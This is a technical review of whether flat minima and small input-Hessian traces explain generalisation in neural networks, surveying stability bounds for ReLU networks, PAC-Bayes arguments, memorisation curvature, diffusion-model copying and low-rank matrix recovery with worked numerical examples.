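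Dherin and colleagues define a network's geometric complexity as the mean squared slope of its outputs before conversion to probabilities. This equals the input trace when the network has one output and fits the data exactly under squared loss. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with various learning rates and batch sizes until every network reached zero training loss. Larger learning rates and smaller batches gave lower geometric complexity and higher test accuracy.

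Their explanation relies on a modified loss rather than linear stability. A gradient step of size η approximately follows the gradient of this loss, L + (η/4)|∇L|². The extra term contains the squared weight gradients of the outputs, each multiplied by a squared residual. It therefore penalizes large output gradients less as the network fits its data, whereas the stability limit still applies at the end of training. The two mechanisms may well act at different stages.

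They also found that stronger L2 regularisation lowers geometric complexity. This is compatible with Granziol's finding that L2 regularisation makes classifiers sharper in weight space, because less steep scores also make a classifier less confident, and lower confidence can increase sharpness.

Gamba, Azizpour and Björkman (2023), in *On the Lipschitz Constant of Deep Networks and Double Descent*, also connect the gradients with respect to weights and inputs for SGD near a critical point. They identify two important quantities, the curvature of the loss and the distance of the weights from their starting values. The distance limits the complexity of the function, even beyond the training data.

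Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, apply the link to attribution maps, which use the input gradient to show which pixels led to a prediction. They prove that, approximately and on average, a larger learning rate does not increase the top eigenvalue of the input Hessian. The proof assumes that SGD has nearly converged to a stable solution and that the loss is twice differentiable. It also assumes that a sum much like the one in Dherin and colleagues' T does not fall as the learning rate rises, which rules out by assumption the main way the link could fail.

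Their experiments are more informative. They trained two image classifiers, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, on Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet. The sensitivity in the table is the most that the input gradient's direction changes under a small shift of the image, on a scale from 0 to about 2.

| Training method | ResNet-50, accuracy | ResNet-50, sensitivity | Transformer, accuracy | Transformer, sensitivity |
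|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77% | 0.61 | 67% | 0.11 |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) | 79% | 0.30 | 66% | 0.10 |
| Penalty on the input gradient | 84% | 0.11 | 74% | 0.08 |
| Large learning rate | 83% | 0.10 | 73% | 0.07 |

A large learning rate worked about as well as penalising the input gradient, which took around four times as long. SAM explicitly seeks flat minima but helped less than either, so a large learning rate may also smooth the function in ways other than by finding flat minima. The spreads are wide (0.61 ± 0.5 for ordinary ResNet-50 training), and the sensitivity measure reflects only the gradient's direction, not its length.

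### Bending in two-layer ReLU networks

For networks with a single hidden layer of ReLU units, flatness also limits how much the learned function bends, and this limit does not depend on how the weights are scaled. Nacson and colleagues bound the kinks of such a network, extending a result that *The Implicit Bias of Minima Stability* (Mulayoff, Michaeli and Soudry, 2021) proved for networks with one input variable.

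With one input x, each kink contributes the size of its change in slope, multiplied by a weight g(x). The proof that the total is at most 1/η − ½ has three steps:

1. SGD with learning rate η can settle at a minimum only if the top eigenvalue of the weight Hessian is at most 2/η. This holds for every batch size, because the average path of SGD is the path of gradient descent.
2. Many weight settings compute the same function f. Even for the flattest of them, the top eigenvalue is at least 1 plus twice the weighted total of the slope changes of f.
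3. Therefore 1 plus twice the weighted total is at most 2/η, and rearranging gives the result.

Because step 2 takes the flattest setting, rescaling the weights does not change the result. The 1 comes from the constant that the network adds to its output, since the output's derivative with respect to this constant is always 1. At a minimum, the trace of the Hessian is at least its top eigenvalue, so the weighted total is also at most half the weight trace, minus ½.

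The weight g(x) is the smaller of two numbers, one for the training points to the left of x and one for those to the right. For the right side it is

(share of points beyond x)² × (their mean distance from x) × √(1 + m²)

where m is their mean position. For many training points spread evenly from −1 to 1 and a learning rate of 0.5, this gives:

| Position of the kink | Weight g | Largest change in slope, if it is the only kink |
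|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.14 | 11 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 77 |
| 0.9 | 0.00017 | 8,700 |

The function may bend about 800 times more sharply at an input of 0.9 than at the centre. A kink near the edge can come from a unit that is active for only a few examples. The unit's weights affect the loss only on those examples, so they add little to the curvature of the average loss.

In one experiment, Mulayoff and colleagues also tripled the learning rate when gradient descent was already close to a minimum. The training loss jumped, and the network reached a different minimum with a visibly smoother function. Their theorem assumes that no kink falls exactly on a training point. A second theorem drops this assumption but adds a term, which is small when the network has only a few more units than kinks.

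### Noisy labels

The result so far is about networks that fit their data exactly, including any noise in the labels. *Stable Minima Cannot Overfit in Univariate ReLU Networks* (Qiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proves that gradient descent with a reasonable learning rate cannot settle at such a solution when the labels are noisy.

In one example, n evenly spaced inputs have labels that are pure noise. With 100 inputs from −1 to 1 and noise of standard deviation 1, neighbouring inputs are 0.02 apart, so a function that joins the points by straight lines changes slope by about 100 at a typical point. The weighted total of these slope changes is roughly 350, and gradient descent can settle on this function only if the learning rate is below about 0.003. In general the total grows like n², so the learning rate would have to shrink like 1/n².

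For networks that do not fit exactly, Qiao and colleagues prove that the weighted total is at most

1/η − ½ + X√(2L)

where L is the training loss and all inputs lie between −X and X, with X at least 1. A network that matches the true function and leaves noise of variance 1 unfitted has a training loss of about ½. If X = 1, the extra term is then 1.

A limit on bending restricts which functions the network can learn, which limits overfitting. Qiao and colleagues prove that, ignoring logarithmic factors, the generalisation gap shrinks at least as fast as n^(−2/5), so ten times as much data cuts the bound by a factor of about 2.5. The result covers only an interval inside the range of the data, where g is not too small. For evenly spread inputs, the middle two thirds of the range is one such interval.

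They also prove that the squared distance from the true function shrinks like n^(−4/5) on such an interval, so ten times the data reduces it by a factor of 6.3. Up to logarithmic factors, no method can achieve a faster rate for functions whose total bending is limited. This result also assumes that the network fits the noisy labels at least as well as the true function does. Their trained networks met this assumption over a wide range of learning rates, but it fails when the learning rate is too high, because no stable function can then bend enough to follow the true function. In their experiments, the error first fell and then rose as they increased the learning rate.

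### Many input dimensions

Most networks have many inputs, which makes the guarantee much weaker. Liang, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality*, study inputs spread evenly over a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions. Each ReLU unit has its kink along a plane, and a plane at distance t from the centre of the ball has a weight in the guarantee proportional to (1 − t)^(d+2). A plane halfway to the edge has an eighth of the central weight for d = 1 and about 1/4,000 of it for d = 10.

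They prove that the largest generalisation gap among stable solutions shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/(2d+2)), ignoring logarithms, and no faster than n^(−2/(d+1)). The table shows how much more data is needed to halve the gap at each rate, leaving out constants that depend on d. For comparison, it includes the known guarantee for networks trained with weight decay, whose gap shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/4) in any dimension.

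| Input dimension | Stable solutions, at least | Stable solutions, at most | Weight decay, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.8 times | 64 times | 16 times |
| 5 | 8 times | 4,096 times | 16 times |
| 10 | 45 times | 4.2 million times | 16 times |
| 20 | 1,450 times | 4.4 trillion times | 16 times |

Flatness is provably a worse guarantee than small weights only above seven dimensions, but from there the difference grows exponentially.

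The lower limit on the gap applies to the worst stable solution, which gradient descent might never find. In Liang and colleagues' experiments, gradient descent found solutions of the same kind. They trained a network with 2,048 hidden units on 512 noisy examples of a linear function with ten inputs, using a learning rate of 0.9. The top eigenvalue hovered around 2.2, the limit for that learning rate. Each unit kept large weights but satisfied the flatness condition because it was active on at most about 10 per cent of the examples. They call this pattern neural shattering.

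The first network had a squared error of 1.105, close to the noise variance of 1, while a network trained with a learning rate of 0.01 and weight decay had an error of 0.055. Liang and colleagues call both figures training error in one place, but they describe the first network as overfitted, which makes sense only if they measured the error against the true function.

These results assume data that fill the ball evenly. Images and similar data lie near surfaces of much lower dimension, so the exponential penalty may be smaller for them. The theory also covers only networks with one hidden layer.

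### Logistic loss

Under squared loss, fitting noise exactly forces a sharp minimum. For classification this is not true. Qiao and Wang (2025), in *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?*, consider n evenly spaced inputs with arbitrary labels of +1 or −1 and the logistic loss, which is cross-entropy for two classes. They construct a network whose score is +γ or −γ at every training point, always with the correct sign, and prove that its top eigenvalue is at most a constant times

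(n²γ + 1)e^(−γ)

For n = 100, this expression is about 4.5 at γ = 10 and 0.0004 at γ = 20. A network that has memorised random labels can therefore be arbitrarily flat if it is confident enough. This proves Granziol's objection about confidence for small ReLU networks.

Flatness still limits how much the learned function bends where the network is unsure. Qiao and Wang call a training point uncertain if the size of its score is at most some threshold γ. Between the leftmost and rightmost uncertain points, a weighted total of the slope changes obeys a limit like the one for squared loss, but larger by a factor of 1/(qp(1 − p)), where q is the share of uncertain points and p is the probability that corresponds to a score of γ. If half the points have scores between −1 and 1, the factor is about 10. If γ must be raised to 5 before all the points count as uncertain, the factor is about 150. If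 no point is uncertain, there is no limit, as with the network that memorised random labels.

To exclude such networks, Qiao and Wang assume that the network fits the data at least as well as the true function does, and that its expected loss on new labels approaches the best possible value as n grows, however slowly. Flatness then improves the rate to about n^(−2/5) within the region where the true function itself is uncertain. Something other than flatness, such as a limit on the size of the weights, must still ensure this convergence.

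The theorem shows that flat, overfitted solutions exist, but not that training finds them. In experiments with 80 to 400 training points, gradient descent with a constant learning rate did not converge to these solutions, especially with more data.

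## Does a small input trace mean a low test error?

Flat weights can keep the slope of the learned function low at the training examples. This helps with new data only if a low slope at those examples goes with a low error elsewhere. In the simplest argument for this link, each new input is a noisy copy of a training input.

### Test inputs as noisy copies

Borovykh and colleagues suppose that a test input equals a training input plus α times an independent standard normal number in every entry, and that the target stays the same. By the averaging rule for random shifts, the loss then rises on average by about

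½α² × input trace

Suppose two networks with five inputs fit an example exactly. The first has slopes (1, ½, ½, ½, ½) with respect to its inputs and an input trace of 2, and the second has slopes (2, 2, 2, 0, 0) and an input trace of 12. With noise of size α = 0.3, their average test losses are 0.09 and 0.54, respectively. If the noise doubles to 0.6, a network needs an input trace of 0.5 to keep its average test loss at 0.09.

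Borovykh and colleagues were considering noisy time series, where the training input and the target, which is the next value of the series, also contain noise. Suppose the same pattern recurs with fresh noise of size α in every value. A network with input trace T that fitted the first occurrence exactly then has an average test loss of about α²(T + 1), provided its slopes do not depend on the particular noise values. That gives 0.27 and 1.17 for the two networks. Both losses are higher than before, but their order is the same, because the extra noise doubles the trace term and adds the same constant to both.

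So if test inputs are noisy copies of training inputs, and two networks fit their training data equally well, the one with the smaller input trace has the lower test error. The networks must fit equally well because the formula gives only the rise in loss from training to test, which is the generalisation gap.

### Ma and Ying's bound

Ma and Ying replace the noise with a condition on distance: most new inputs must lie close to some training input. In short form, their result is

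test error ≲ n^(1/k) δ² + εM²

The test error here is the mean squared difference between the network and the true function on new inputs. The other symbols are:

- n, the number of training examples
- δ, a distance, and ε, the largest share of new inputs that may lie farther than δ from every training input
- M, a cap on the size of the network's outputs and of the true values
- k, the order to which the solution is stable under SGD

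The sign ≲ hides constant factors, which include the learning rate and the batch size.

The bound follows from limits on how far the network can differ from the true function. The two agree at every training input. At a new input within δ of a training input, they differ by at most δ times the sum of their slopes. At any other new input they differ by at most 2M, and such inputs make up at most a fraction ε of the total.

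The factor n^(1/k) comes from turning a limit on the average slope into a limit on the steepest one. If the squared slopes at 10,000 examples average 1, a single example could still have a squared slope of 10,000. A limit on the average of higher powers leaves less room for such an outlier. For n = 10,000, δ = 0.1, ε = 0.01 and M = 1, and with the hidden constants set to 1, the bound is:

| Order of stability k | First term | Second term | Bound |
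|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.01 | 100.01 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.01 | 1.01 |
| 5 | 0.063 | 0.01 | 0.073 |
| 10 | 0.025 | 0.01 | 0.035 |

Two functions with values between −1 and 1 can have a squared difference of at most 4, so the bound in the first row is useless. Yet k = 1 corresponds to the input trace, the average squared slope at fitted points. The bound is loose there because the proof applies the steepest slope to every new input. If new inputs were spread evenly among the training examples, and the slopes changed little near each example, the proof could use the average squared slope instead and the factor n would disappear.

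In the full theorem, the factor in front of δ² also contains the number of input entries, the size of the first-layer weights, and the number of weights to the power 1/k. With 784 pixels, 60,000 images, a million weights, batches of 20, a learning rate of 0.1, k = 10, and everything else in the factor set to 1, the factor is about six million, so δ must be below 0.0004 for the first term to fall under 1. The theorem shows which quantities matter, but it does not give a usable estimate of test error. It also assumes labels without noise, since a network that fits noisy labels is wrong even at the training inputs.

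### Test inputs far from the training data

Ma and Ying's bound goes to zero as the training set grows only if δ shrinks faster than n^(−1/(2k)). Litman and Guo (2026) note in *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning* that the largest distance from a point on a D-dimensional surface to the nearest of n training points shrinks like n^(−1/D). At that rate, δ would shrink fast enough in any dimension below 2k, although Ma and Ying put the limit at dimensions below k. In ten dimensions, halving the distance takes 1,024 times as much data, and a million examples reduce it only to about a quarter of the width of the data. A second-order approximation around a training point is of little use at such distances.

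Image classifiers are nevertheless right about most test images. *Neural Expansion* (2026) offers an explanation that depends on direction. It defines a generalisation interval as the distance from a training input, in a given direction, to the point where the predicted class changes. If the network is close to linear over that distance, the interval is at least the margin (the gap between the correct class's score and the next highest) divided by the rate at which the scores change in that direction. With a margin of 4, the interval is at least 2 in a direction where the scores change at a rate of 2, and at least 400 where they change at a rate of 0.01.

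Most directions are insensitive. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, whose images each have 3,072 input values, the final hidden layer responded strongly to only 10 to 15 directions. In a small network trained on handwritten digits, the average interval grew from about 7 after one epoch (one pass through the training data) to 11.5 after 50. The intervals grew in the insensitive directions and shrank in the most sensitive ones.

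A test image can therefore lie far from every training image and still get the same class as one of them, as long as the two differ mainly in insensitive directions. The input trace sums the curvature over all directions and does not show which ones separate test images from training images. A long interval also only means that the prediction is stable, and a stable prediction can be wrong. *Neural Expansion* reports a correlation of 0.99 between interval length and test accuracy over ten epochs of training, but almost any quantity that rises steadily during training would show a similar correlation.

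### Steep targets and constant functions

The noise argument needs the right answer to stay the same when the input moves. Suppose instead that the true function is 3x and that the training inputs are the whole numbers. Consider two networks that fit every training example:

| Network | Input trace | Test loss, inputs spread evenly |
|---|---|---|
| The line 3x | 9 | 0 |
| A staircase, level around each whole number, with steps halfway between | 0 | 0.375 |

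The staircase has the smaller trace and the higher test loss. If the inputs differed from whole numbers only because of measurement noise, the staircase would have the lower test loss. With noise of size 0.1, its loss would be practically zero and the line's would be 0.045. Which network is better depends on whether differences between inputs are noise or signal, and we can't determine that from either network's trace. Ma and Ying's theorem includes an extra term for this, 2M₂²δ², where M₂ is an upper bound on the slope of the true function, so making the network flatter does not reduce the term.

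In the extreme case, a constant function has zero slope and zero Laplacian, so its input trace is 0 on any data, but its test error can be high. If the inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 2 and the target is 3x, always predicting 3 gives a test loss of 1.5. On ten equally common classes, a constant prediction is wrong 90 per cent of the time. The noise argument still holds, since the gap between training and test loss is zero, but it puts no limit on the training loss. Ma and Ying exclude constant functions by considering only networks that fit the data, but constant functions do occur in practice, as with the dead networks on the amylase task.

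### Two networks that agree on all the training data

The input trace describes the function only at the training points. Take two training examples, (0, 0) and (1, 1), and two functions that fit both:

f(x) = x and f̃(x) = x + 80x²(1 − x)²

The added term and its slope are zero at 0 and at 1, so both functions have a slope of 1 there and an input trace of 1. At x = 0.5, f predicts 0.5 and f̃ predicts 5.5.

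Litman and Guo extend this idea to an entire training run. Starting from any smooth network F with weights w and input z, they define

F̃(w, z) = F(w, z) + ψ(z)φ(w)

where ψ and its slope are zero at every training input but ψ is not zero at some test input, and φ changes in the course of training. At the training inputs the extra term adds nothing to the outputs or to their derivatives with respect to the weights. Two runs from the same starting weights therefore follow the same path and have the same training loss at every step, but their predictions at the test input change by different amounts.

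The two networks therefore have the same weight trace throughout, because the second derivatives with respect to the weights also contain the factor ψ, which is zero. Once the residuals vanish, the networks also have the same input trace, so the traces can't be used to determine which network has the lower test error.

The construction is artificial because its extra term has the locations of the training inputs built into it, which no ordinary architecture does. It proves that drawing conclusions about new data from the training points requires a further assumption, but not that trained networks behave this way. The missing assumption is a limit on how large the derivatives get between the training points. Infinite differentiability is not enough, since both networks have it.

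With such a limit, Litman and Guo bound the test error by the sum of two terms. The first is for the training error, and the second multiplies the size of the derivatives up to order m, over the whole data surface, by the distance between training points to the power m. A related bound on how far training determines test predictions is useful only when m is much larger than the dimension of the data.

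### Sensitivity and test loss across networks

None of these arguments is conclusive, so the evidence from trained networks matters more. The idea of choosing networks by their sensitivity to the input goes back at least to 1995, when Dimopoulos, Bourret and Lek tested it on small networks and synthetic data. Novak, Bahri and colleagues returned to it in 2018, comparing the generalisation gap of fully connected image classifiers with the length of the gradient of the class probabilities with respect to the input.

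In *Generalization Comparison of Deep Neural Networks via Output Sensitivity*, Forouzesh, Salehi and Thiran extended the comparison to convolutional networks and regression. They added random noise to the input and measured the variance of the resulting change in the network's output, before the softmax function turns class scores into probabilities. For a network with one output and small noise of variance σ², this sensitivity is about σ² times the mean squared slope. At a solution that fits its data under squared loss, it is therefore also about σ² times the input trace.

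They trained AlexNet, VGG and ResNet image classifiers of many widths on part of CIFAR-10 and plotted the logarithm of the test loss against the logarithm of the sensitivity, averaging each point over ten runs. The correlation was 0.97, compared with 0.96 among fully connected networks with two to seven layers and 0.77 among networks that predicted Boston house prices.

Their explanation relies on variance. If one trains the same architecture many times, the expected squared error splits into the error of the average prediction (the bias) and the spread of the predictions around it (the variance). A ReLU network without bias constants scales its output in proportion to its input, so random weights amplify the input and the noise by the same factor. For K classes this gives

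variance ≈ ((K − 1)/K) × sensitivity × (mean square of an input entry / σ²)

With ten classes, inputs of mean square 1, noise of variance 0.01 and a sensitivity of 0.001, the formula gives a variance of 0.09. Its derivation treats the trained weights as random and independent, which Forouzesh and colleagues call a strong assumption. The formula also leaves out the bias, so it can track test loss only when the training loss is near zero and there are enough examples. It fails when labels are random, because the sensitivity does not depend on the labels.

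The correlation of 0.97 is less impressive than it looks. Forouzesh and colleagues point out that dividing a classifier's scores by a constant divides the test loss by roughly that constant and the sensitivity by its square, without changing any decisions. Networks that differ only in the scale of their scores would therefore lie on a straight line in the plot, even though they all make the same mistakes.

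Many of the networks differed enormously in scale because they started from standard normal weights. For such a network with M layers of H units, D inputs and K outputs, the untrained sensitivity is (D/K)(H/2)^M σ², where σ² is the noise variance. With four layers of 500 units on CIFAR-10, that is about 1.2 trillion times σ². Sensitivity before training had a correlation of 0.98 with test loss after training, so much of the pattern was already present in the starting weights. Forouzesh and colleagues excluded the usual initialisation schemes from that test, and those schemes make the untrained sensitivity the same for every width.

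The definition is also odd because the formula, as written, averages the scores of all classes before taking the variance. Adding the same number to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so this average has no effect on the predictions.

A comparison of VGG and ResNet classifiers with up to 87 per cent test accuracy is more relevant to the input trace. The table shows how four measures correlate with test loss.

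| Measure | On the class scores | On the probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Output change under input noise | 0.65 | 0.38 |
| Length of the exact input gradient | 0.41 | 0.12 |

Both measures correlate less with test loss when computed on the probabilities, which respond less to the input as a classifier becomes more confident. The same effect shrinks the input trace under cross-entropy, so the trace's correlation with test loss is probably closer to the correlations in the right-hand column. The noise measure may do better than the exact gradient because it shifts the input by a finite amount, which can cross kinks in the network's function.

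### Curvature at memorised examples

Other researchers have used input curvature to compare examples within one training set rather than different networks. Feldman defined an example's memorisation score as the probability that a network classifies the example correctly after training with it, minus the probability after training without it. If the two probabilities are 0.95 and 0.10, the score is 0.85. Feldman and Zhang (2020) estimated these scores by training thousands of networks.

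Garg and colleagues tried to approximate Feldman and Zhang's memorisation scores with a single ResNet-18 by averaging the trace of the squared input Hessian over all training epochs. With weight decay, the cosine similarity between the two sets of scores was 0.82 on CIFAR-100 and 0.72 on ImageNet. But even unrelated lists of positive numbers can have a high cosine similarity. It is about 0.75 for random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and about 0.5 for exponentially distributed ones. Memorisation scores are skewed towards zero, so the chance level here is probably nearer 0.5.

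In a second, more convincing test, Garg and colleagues gave some of the training images wrong labels, trained the network until it had memorised them, and checked whether these images had the highest curvature. The table gives the probability, in per cent, that a randomly chosen mislabelled image scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Confident Learning is an established method of finding label errors from cross-validated predictions.

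| Labels changed | CIFAR-10, curvature | CIFAR-10, Confident Learning | CIFAR-100, curvature | CIFAR-100, Confident Learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97.4 | 92.4 | 90.9 | 83.1 |
| 4% | 95.5 | 93.4 | 88.3 | 85.3 |
| 10% | 92.9 | 93.4 | 84.3 | 84.6 |

High-curvature images also revealed errors in the original datasets. Without weight decay, 36 of the 60 CIFAR-100 images with the highest curvature belonged to pairs of the same picture with different labels, such as "girl" and "baby". The network can fit such a pair, if at all, only by changing its prediction very steeply.

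Ravikumar and colleagues prove an upper bound on an example's memorisation score. The bound is the example's expected input curvature, in a network trained without it, divided by a cap L on the loss, plus a constant. One term of the constant is (4m − 1)γ/L, where m is the number of training examples and γ is a limit on the generalisation gap. With m = 50,000, γ = 0.01 and L = 10, this term is about 200, which makes the bound uninformative because a memorisation score can't exceed 1. The theorem also assumes a small generalisation gap, so it can't explain why low curvature would produce one.

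Their experiment used 1,000 CIFAR-100 networks and 100 ImageNet networks. They sorted the training images into 50 bins by memorisation score and plotted each bin's average score against the highest curvature in the bin. The points lie close to a straight line, except at the ends. The maximum fits a theorem about upper bounds, but it hides how much the curvature varies within a bin, so the plot doesn't show how well curvature predicts the memorisation of a single image.

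Even if curvature measured memorisation perfectly, less memorisation would not always mean lower test error. Ravikumar and colleagues cite Feldman's result that, under certain conditions, a method must memorise to reach the best possible test error. These conditions hold when the data contain many rare cases. For example, a network may have to memorise its only example of a rare kind of bird to recognise the next one.

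Differential privacy limits how much any one example can influence the trained network. Ravikumar and colleagues prove an upper bound on average input curvature that is lowest when privacy is strictest. But in the limit of perfect privacy, the network cannot depend on its training data at all, so it does no better than an untrained one.

### Copying in diffusion models

Diffusion models generate images by removing noise, and sometimes reproduce their training images. Detecting this normally requires generating thousands of images and comparing them with the training set. Sule, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models*, tested whether input curvature, again squared, could replace that procedure. They trained six models on 128 to 4,096 ImageNet pictures and two on 128 and 10,240 photographs of faces. They generated 10,000 images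 from each model at intervals during training and counted an image as a copy if it was much closer to its nearest training image than to the second nearest.

Average curvature at the training images rose with the share of copies, but it began rising before any copying started, so a rise alone does not indicate copying. Curvature at held-out images was more informative because it stayed close to the training curvature at first and diverged from it when copying accelerated. On ImageNet, held-out curvature reached a minimum and then rose as the models copied heavily.

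Sule and colleagues suggest stopping training when the relative difference between the two curvatures passes a threshold. On ImageNet, the difference peaked at around 100,000 steps, when most of the models were already copying, and they acknowledge that a better statistic is needed to detect when copying begins.

Late in training, a classifier's growing confidence lowers the curvature at the training images. This effect is absent from diffusion models trained with squared error. In both kinds of model, curvature at held-out inputs rises with overfitting.

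Once copying was heavy, the face model reproduced every training image, some much more often than others, and an image's curvature did not predict how often it was copied. To study single images, Sule and colleagues removed the ten most copied ones and retrained the model. For most of the run, the new model's curvature at the removed images roughly followed the difference in loss between the two models. At the end, the curvature rose while the difference kept changing in the same direction as before.

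They also prove a bound on the effect of removing one training image. Its leading term is the curvature times the squared distance from that image to the nearest other training image. The bound as written uses the squared size of the Hessian, but the expansion it is based on has the size itself, so the bound is unreliable when the curvature is below 1.

The ImageNet models also show that a smaller input curvature doesn't always mean a lower test error. Throughout training, their loss on held-out images fell, even while they were copying, and their curvature at the training images rose. The earliest stage of a run therefore had both the lowest training curvature and the highest test loss.

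## Do flat minima guarantee a low test error?

A small input trace does not guarantee a low test error, because it describes the learned function only at the training points. The weight trace also comes from the training points alone, yet people often expect more of it, since every input passes through the same weights. The slogan "flat minima generalise", where a solution generalises if its test error is low, can mean any of these claims:

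- **Every flat solution generalises.** Any interpolating solution whose trace lies below some threshold has a low test error.
- **The flattest solution generalises.** An interpolating solution with the smallest possible trace has a low test error. If several solutions tie for the smallest trace, this must hold for all of them.
- **Flatter solutions tend to generalise better.** Among the networks that people actually train, a smaller trace usually goes with a lower test error.

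A single solution with the smallest possible trace and a high test error disproves both the claim that every flat solution generalises and the claim that the flattest solution does. It does not disprove that flat solutions tend to generalise, because training may never find that solution. For two-layer ReLU networks with one-dimensional inputs, the stability results support the claim that every flat solution generalises, but this support weakens quickly as the input dimension grows.

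### Noise on the weights

The most common general argument comes from PAC-Bayes theory, a branch of learning theory that bounds the test loss of a randomly perturbed network. It goes as follows:

1. Before seeing the data, choose a probability distribution over the weights, known as the prior. A typical choice is a normal distribution around zero with standard deviation s.
2. Train the network, and add independent normal noise of the same size s to the learned weights w.
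3. Work out how far the noisy weights are from the prior. The standard measure of this distance is |w|²/(2s²).
4. Work out how much the noise raises the training loss. For small s, this is about ½s² tr H.
5. Combine the two costs into a bound on the test loss.

In the form that Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026) use in *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, and with the approximation from step 4, the average test loss of the noisy network is at most about

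½s² tr H + 2√( b²/(2n) × (|w|²/(2s²) + ln(1/δ)) )

for a network that fits its n training examples exactly. The bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ, and b limits how much the loss varies between examples. Large noise makes the first term large, and small noise makes the second term large. If the weights have a squared length of 100, the trace is 100, b is 1 and there are 10,000 examples, the best choice is s = 0.1, and the bound is about 1.5. If the trace falls to 10, the best s is 0.22 and the bound is about 0.7.

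With the best s, and without the small term in δ, the bound works out to

1.5 × (b² |w|² tr H / n)^(1/3)

So the argument requires the product of the trace and the squared length of the weights to be small compared with n, and a small trace alone does not ensure this. Lintilhac and Shaikh suggest that using the product makes the bound more robust to rescaling, because a rescaling that lowers one factor often raises the other. But in the two-weight network the two factors are equal, and moving from a = w = 1 to w = 10, a = 0.1 raises both from 2 to 100.01. This makes the bound almost 14 times larger without changing the function.

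The short formula also fails when the trace is tiny. A classifier that has memorised random labels with high confidence has a trace near zero, so the formula implies a low test loss. But the best noise scale s is then so large that the approximation ½s² tr H does not hold. A valid bound has to use the actual rise in loss.

Lintilhac and Shaikh apply the argument to small transformers, the type of network behind current language models. The networks learn functions of T bits, each a weighted sum of k parity checks. A parity check tests whether a particular set of q bits contains an even number of ones. They hand-build a transformer that computes the target function exactly, and prove that its trace is at most of order kq³. They then assume that a trained network's weight vector is no longer than the hand-built network's, and that its trace, averaged over the noise, is no larger. In their experiments,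 both quantities were about 100 times smaller in the trained networks, so the assumption held. As the bound predicts, the generalisation gap grew faster than linearly with q, and more steeply when k was larger.

For ten checks on pairs of bits and T = 20, the bound is useful with 8,192 examples only if one estimates the effect of noise on the trace from experiments. With the proven limit on that effect, the bound needs about two billion examples. There are only about a million different strings of 20 bits, so such a training set would contain each one some 2,000 times on average.

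### Low-rank matrices

For some simple models, the flattest solution provably generalises without any separate condition on the length of the weights. *Flat minima generalize for low-rank matrix recovery* (Ding, Drusvyatskiy and colleagues, 2022) studies an unknown matrix M of low rank r, meaning that all its rows are combinations of r rows. The model is a product LRᵀ of two weight matrices, in effect a linear network with one hidden layer of any width. Each training example consists of a known matrix Aᵢ and the number ⟨Aᵢ, M⟩, the sum of the products of their matching entries.

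If three entries of a 2 × 2 matrix are known to be 1 and the fourth is unknown, then for any number t, some network fits the known entries exactly and predicts t for the fourth. The smallest trace among the networks that predict t is 2.31 for t = 0, 2 for t = 1, and 2.67 for t = 2. The lowest value over all t is at t = 1, where the two rows are equal and the matrix has rank 1. The flattest solution therefore predicts the missing entry exactly if the true matrix has rank 1, but it is wrong if the true entry is 0.

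The proof for larger matrices turns the trace into a quantity that statisticians already understood. For a d × d matrix and measurements with independent standard normal entries, the argument is:

1. At an interpolating solution, the trace is the mean squared length of the output's gradient. The gradient of ⟨Aᵢ, LRᵀ⟩ is AᵢR with respect to L and AᵢᵀL with respect to R, so tr H is the average of |AᵢR|² + |AᵢᵀL|².
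2. Over many random measurements, this average is close to d(|L|² + |R|²), where |L|² is the sum of the squared entries of L.
3. For a given product X = LRᵀ, the smallest possible value of |L|² + |R|² is twice the nuclear norm of X, which is the sum of its singular values (the factors by which a matrix stretches space along perpendicular directions). In the two-weight network, this is the inequality a² + w² ≥ 2|aw|.
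4. The flattest solution therefore has nearly the smallest nuclear norm among all matrices that fit the measurements.
5. Suppose that M + Z also fits. Then every measurement of Z is zero. With enough random measurements, this cannot happen for a low-rank Z, so Z must stretch space in many directions. M uses only r directions, and Z can reduce the nuclear norm only there. Everywhere else it adds to the norm, and this addition is larger. M is therefore the only minimiser.

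Step 2 is an approximation, so the flattest solution minimises a slightly distorted nuclear norm. Ding and colleagues prove that step 5 still holds. If M is a d₁ × d₂ matrix of rank r and the number of measurements exceeds a constant times r(d₁ + d₂), then with high probability every flattest solution equals M exactly. For a 100 × 100 matrix of rank 2, r(d₁ + d₂) is 400, while the matrix has 10,000 entries. When M is not square, they weight the two factors' shares of the trace to allow for the different dimensions.

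The same method applies to networks with one hidden layer whose units square their inputs instead of applying a ReLU. When such a network generates the labels and the inputs are normally distributed, the flattest solution recovers that network exactly from a number of examples proportional to the input dimension.

The result is weaker when the measurements are single entries, as in the 2 × 2 example. For a 10,000 × 10,000 matrix of rank 5, leaving out constants, the theorem requires about 68 per cent of the entries to guarantee a relative error of 10 per cent. Minimising the nuclear norm directly recovers the matrix exactly from less than 1 per cent of them. In Ding and colleagues' experiments, flat solutions also recovered the matrix exactly, so they probably do better than the theorem guarantees.

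Gatmiry, Reddi and colleagues (2023), in *The Inductive Bias of Flatness Regularization for Deep Matrix Factorization*, extend the argument to products of K weight matrices. For a d × d matrix with nuclear norm N and suitable random measurements, the smallest trace among all factorisations is close to

K d^(2/K) N^(2 − 2/K)

This grows with N at every depth, so the flattest solution again has nearly the smallest nuclear norm. That solution's squared error is at most of order dN²/n, up to logarithmic factors. Gatmiry and colleagues do not prove exact recovery for deep products.

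They compare this with choosing the matrix that fits the measurements and has the smallest sum of squared entries. With 600 measurements of a 60 × 60 matrix, the expected squared error of that choice is 83 per cent of the sum of the true matrix's squared entries. They also ran experiments of this size with a rank-3 matrix and networks of 2 to 10 layers. When they trained using SGD with random noise added to the labels, a method known to reduce the trace, the nuclear norm fell to the smallest possible value and the test loss dropped sharply. SGD without the noise found solutions with a much higher test loss.

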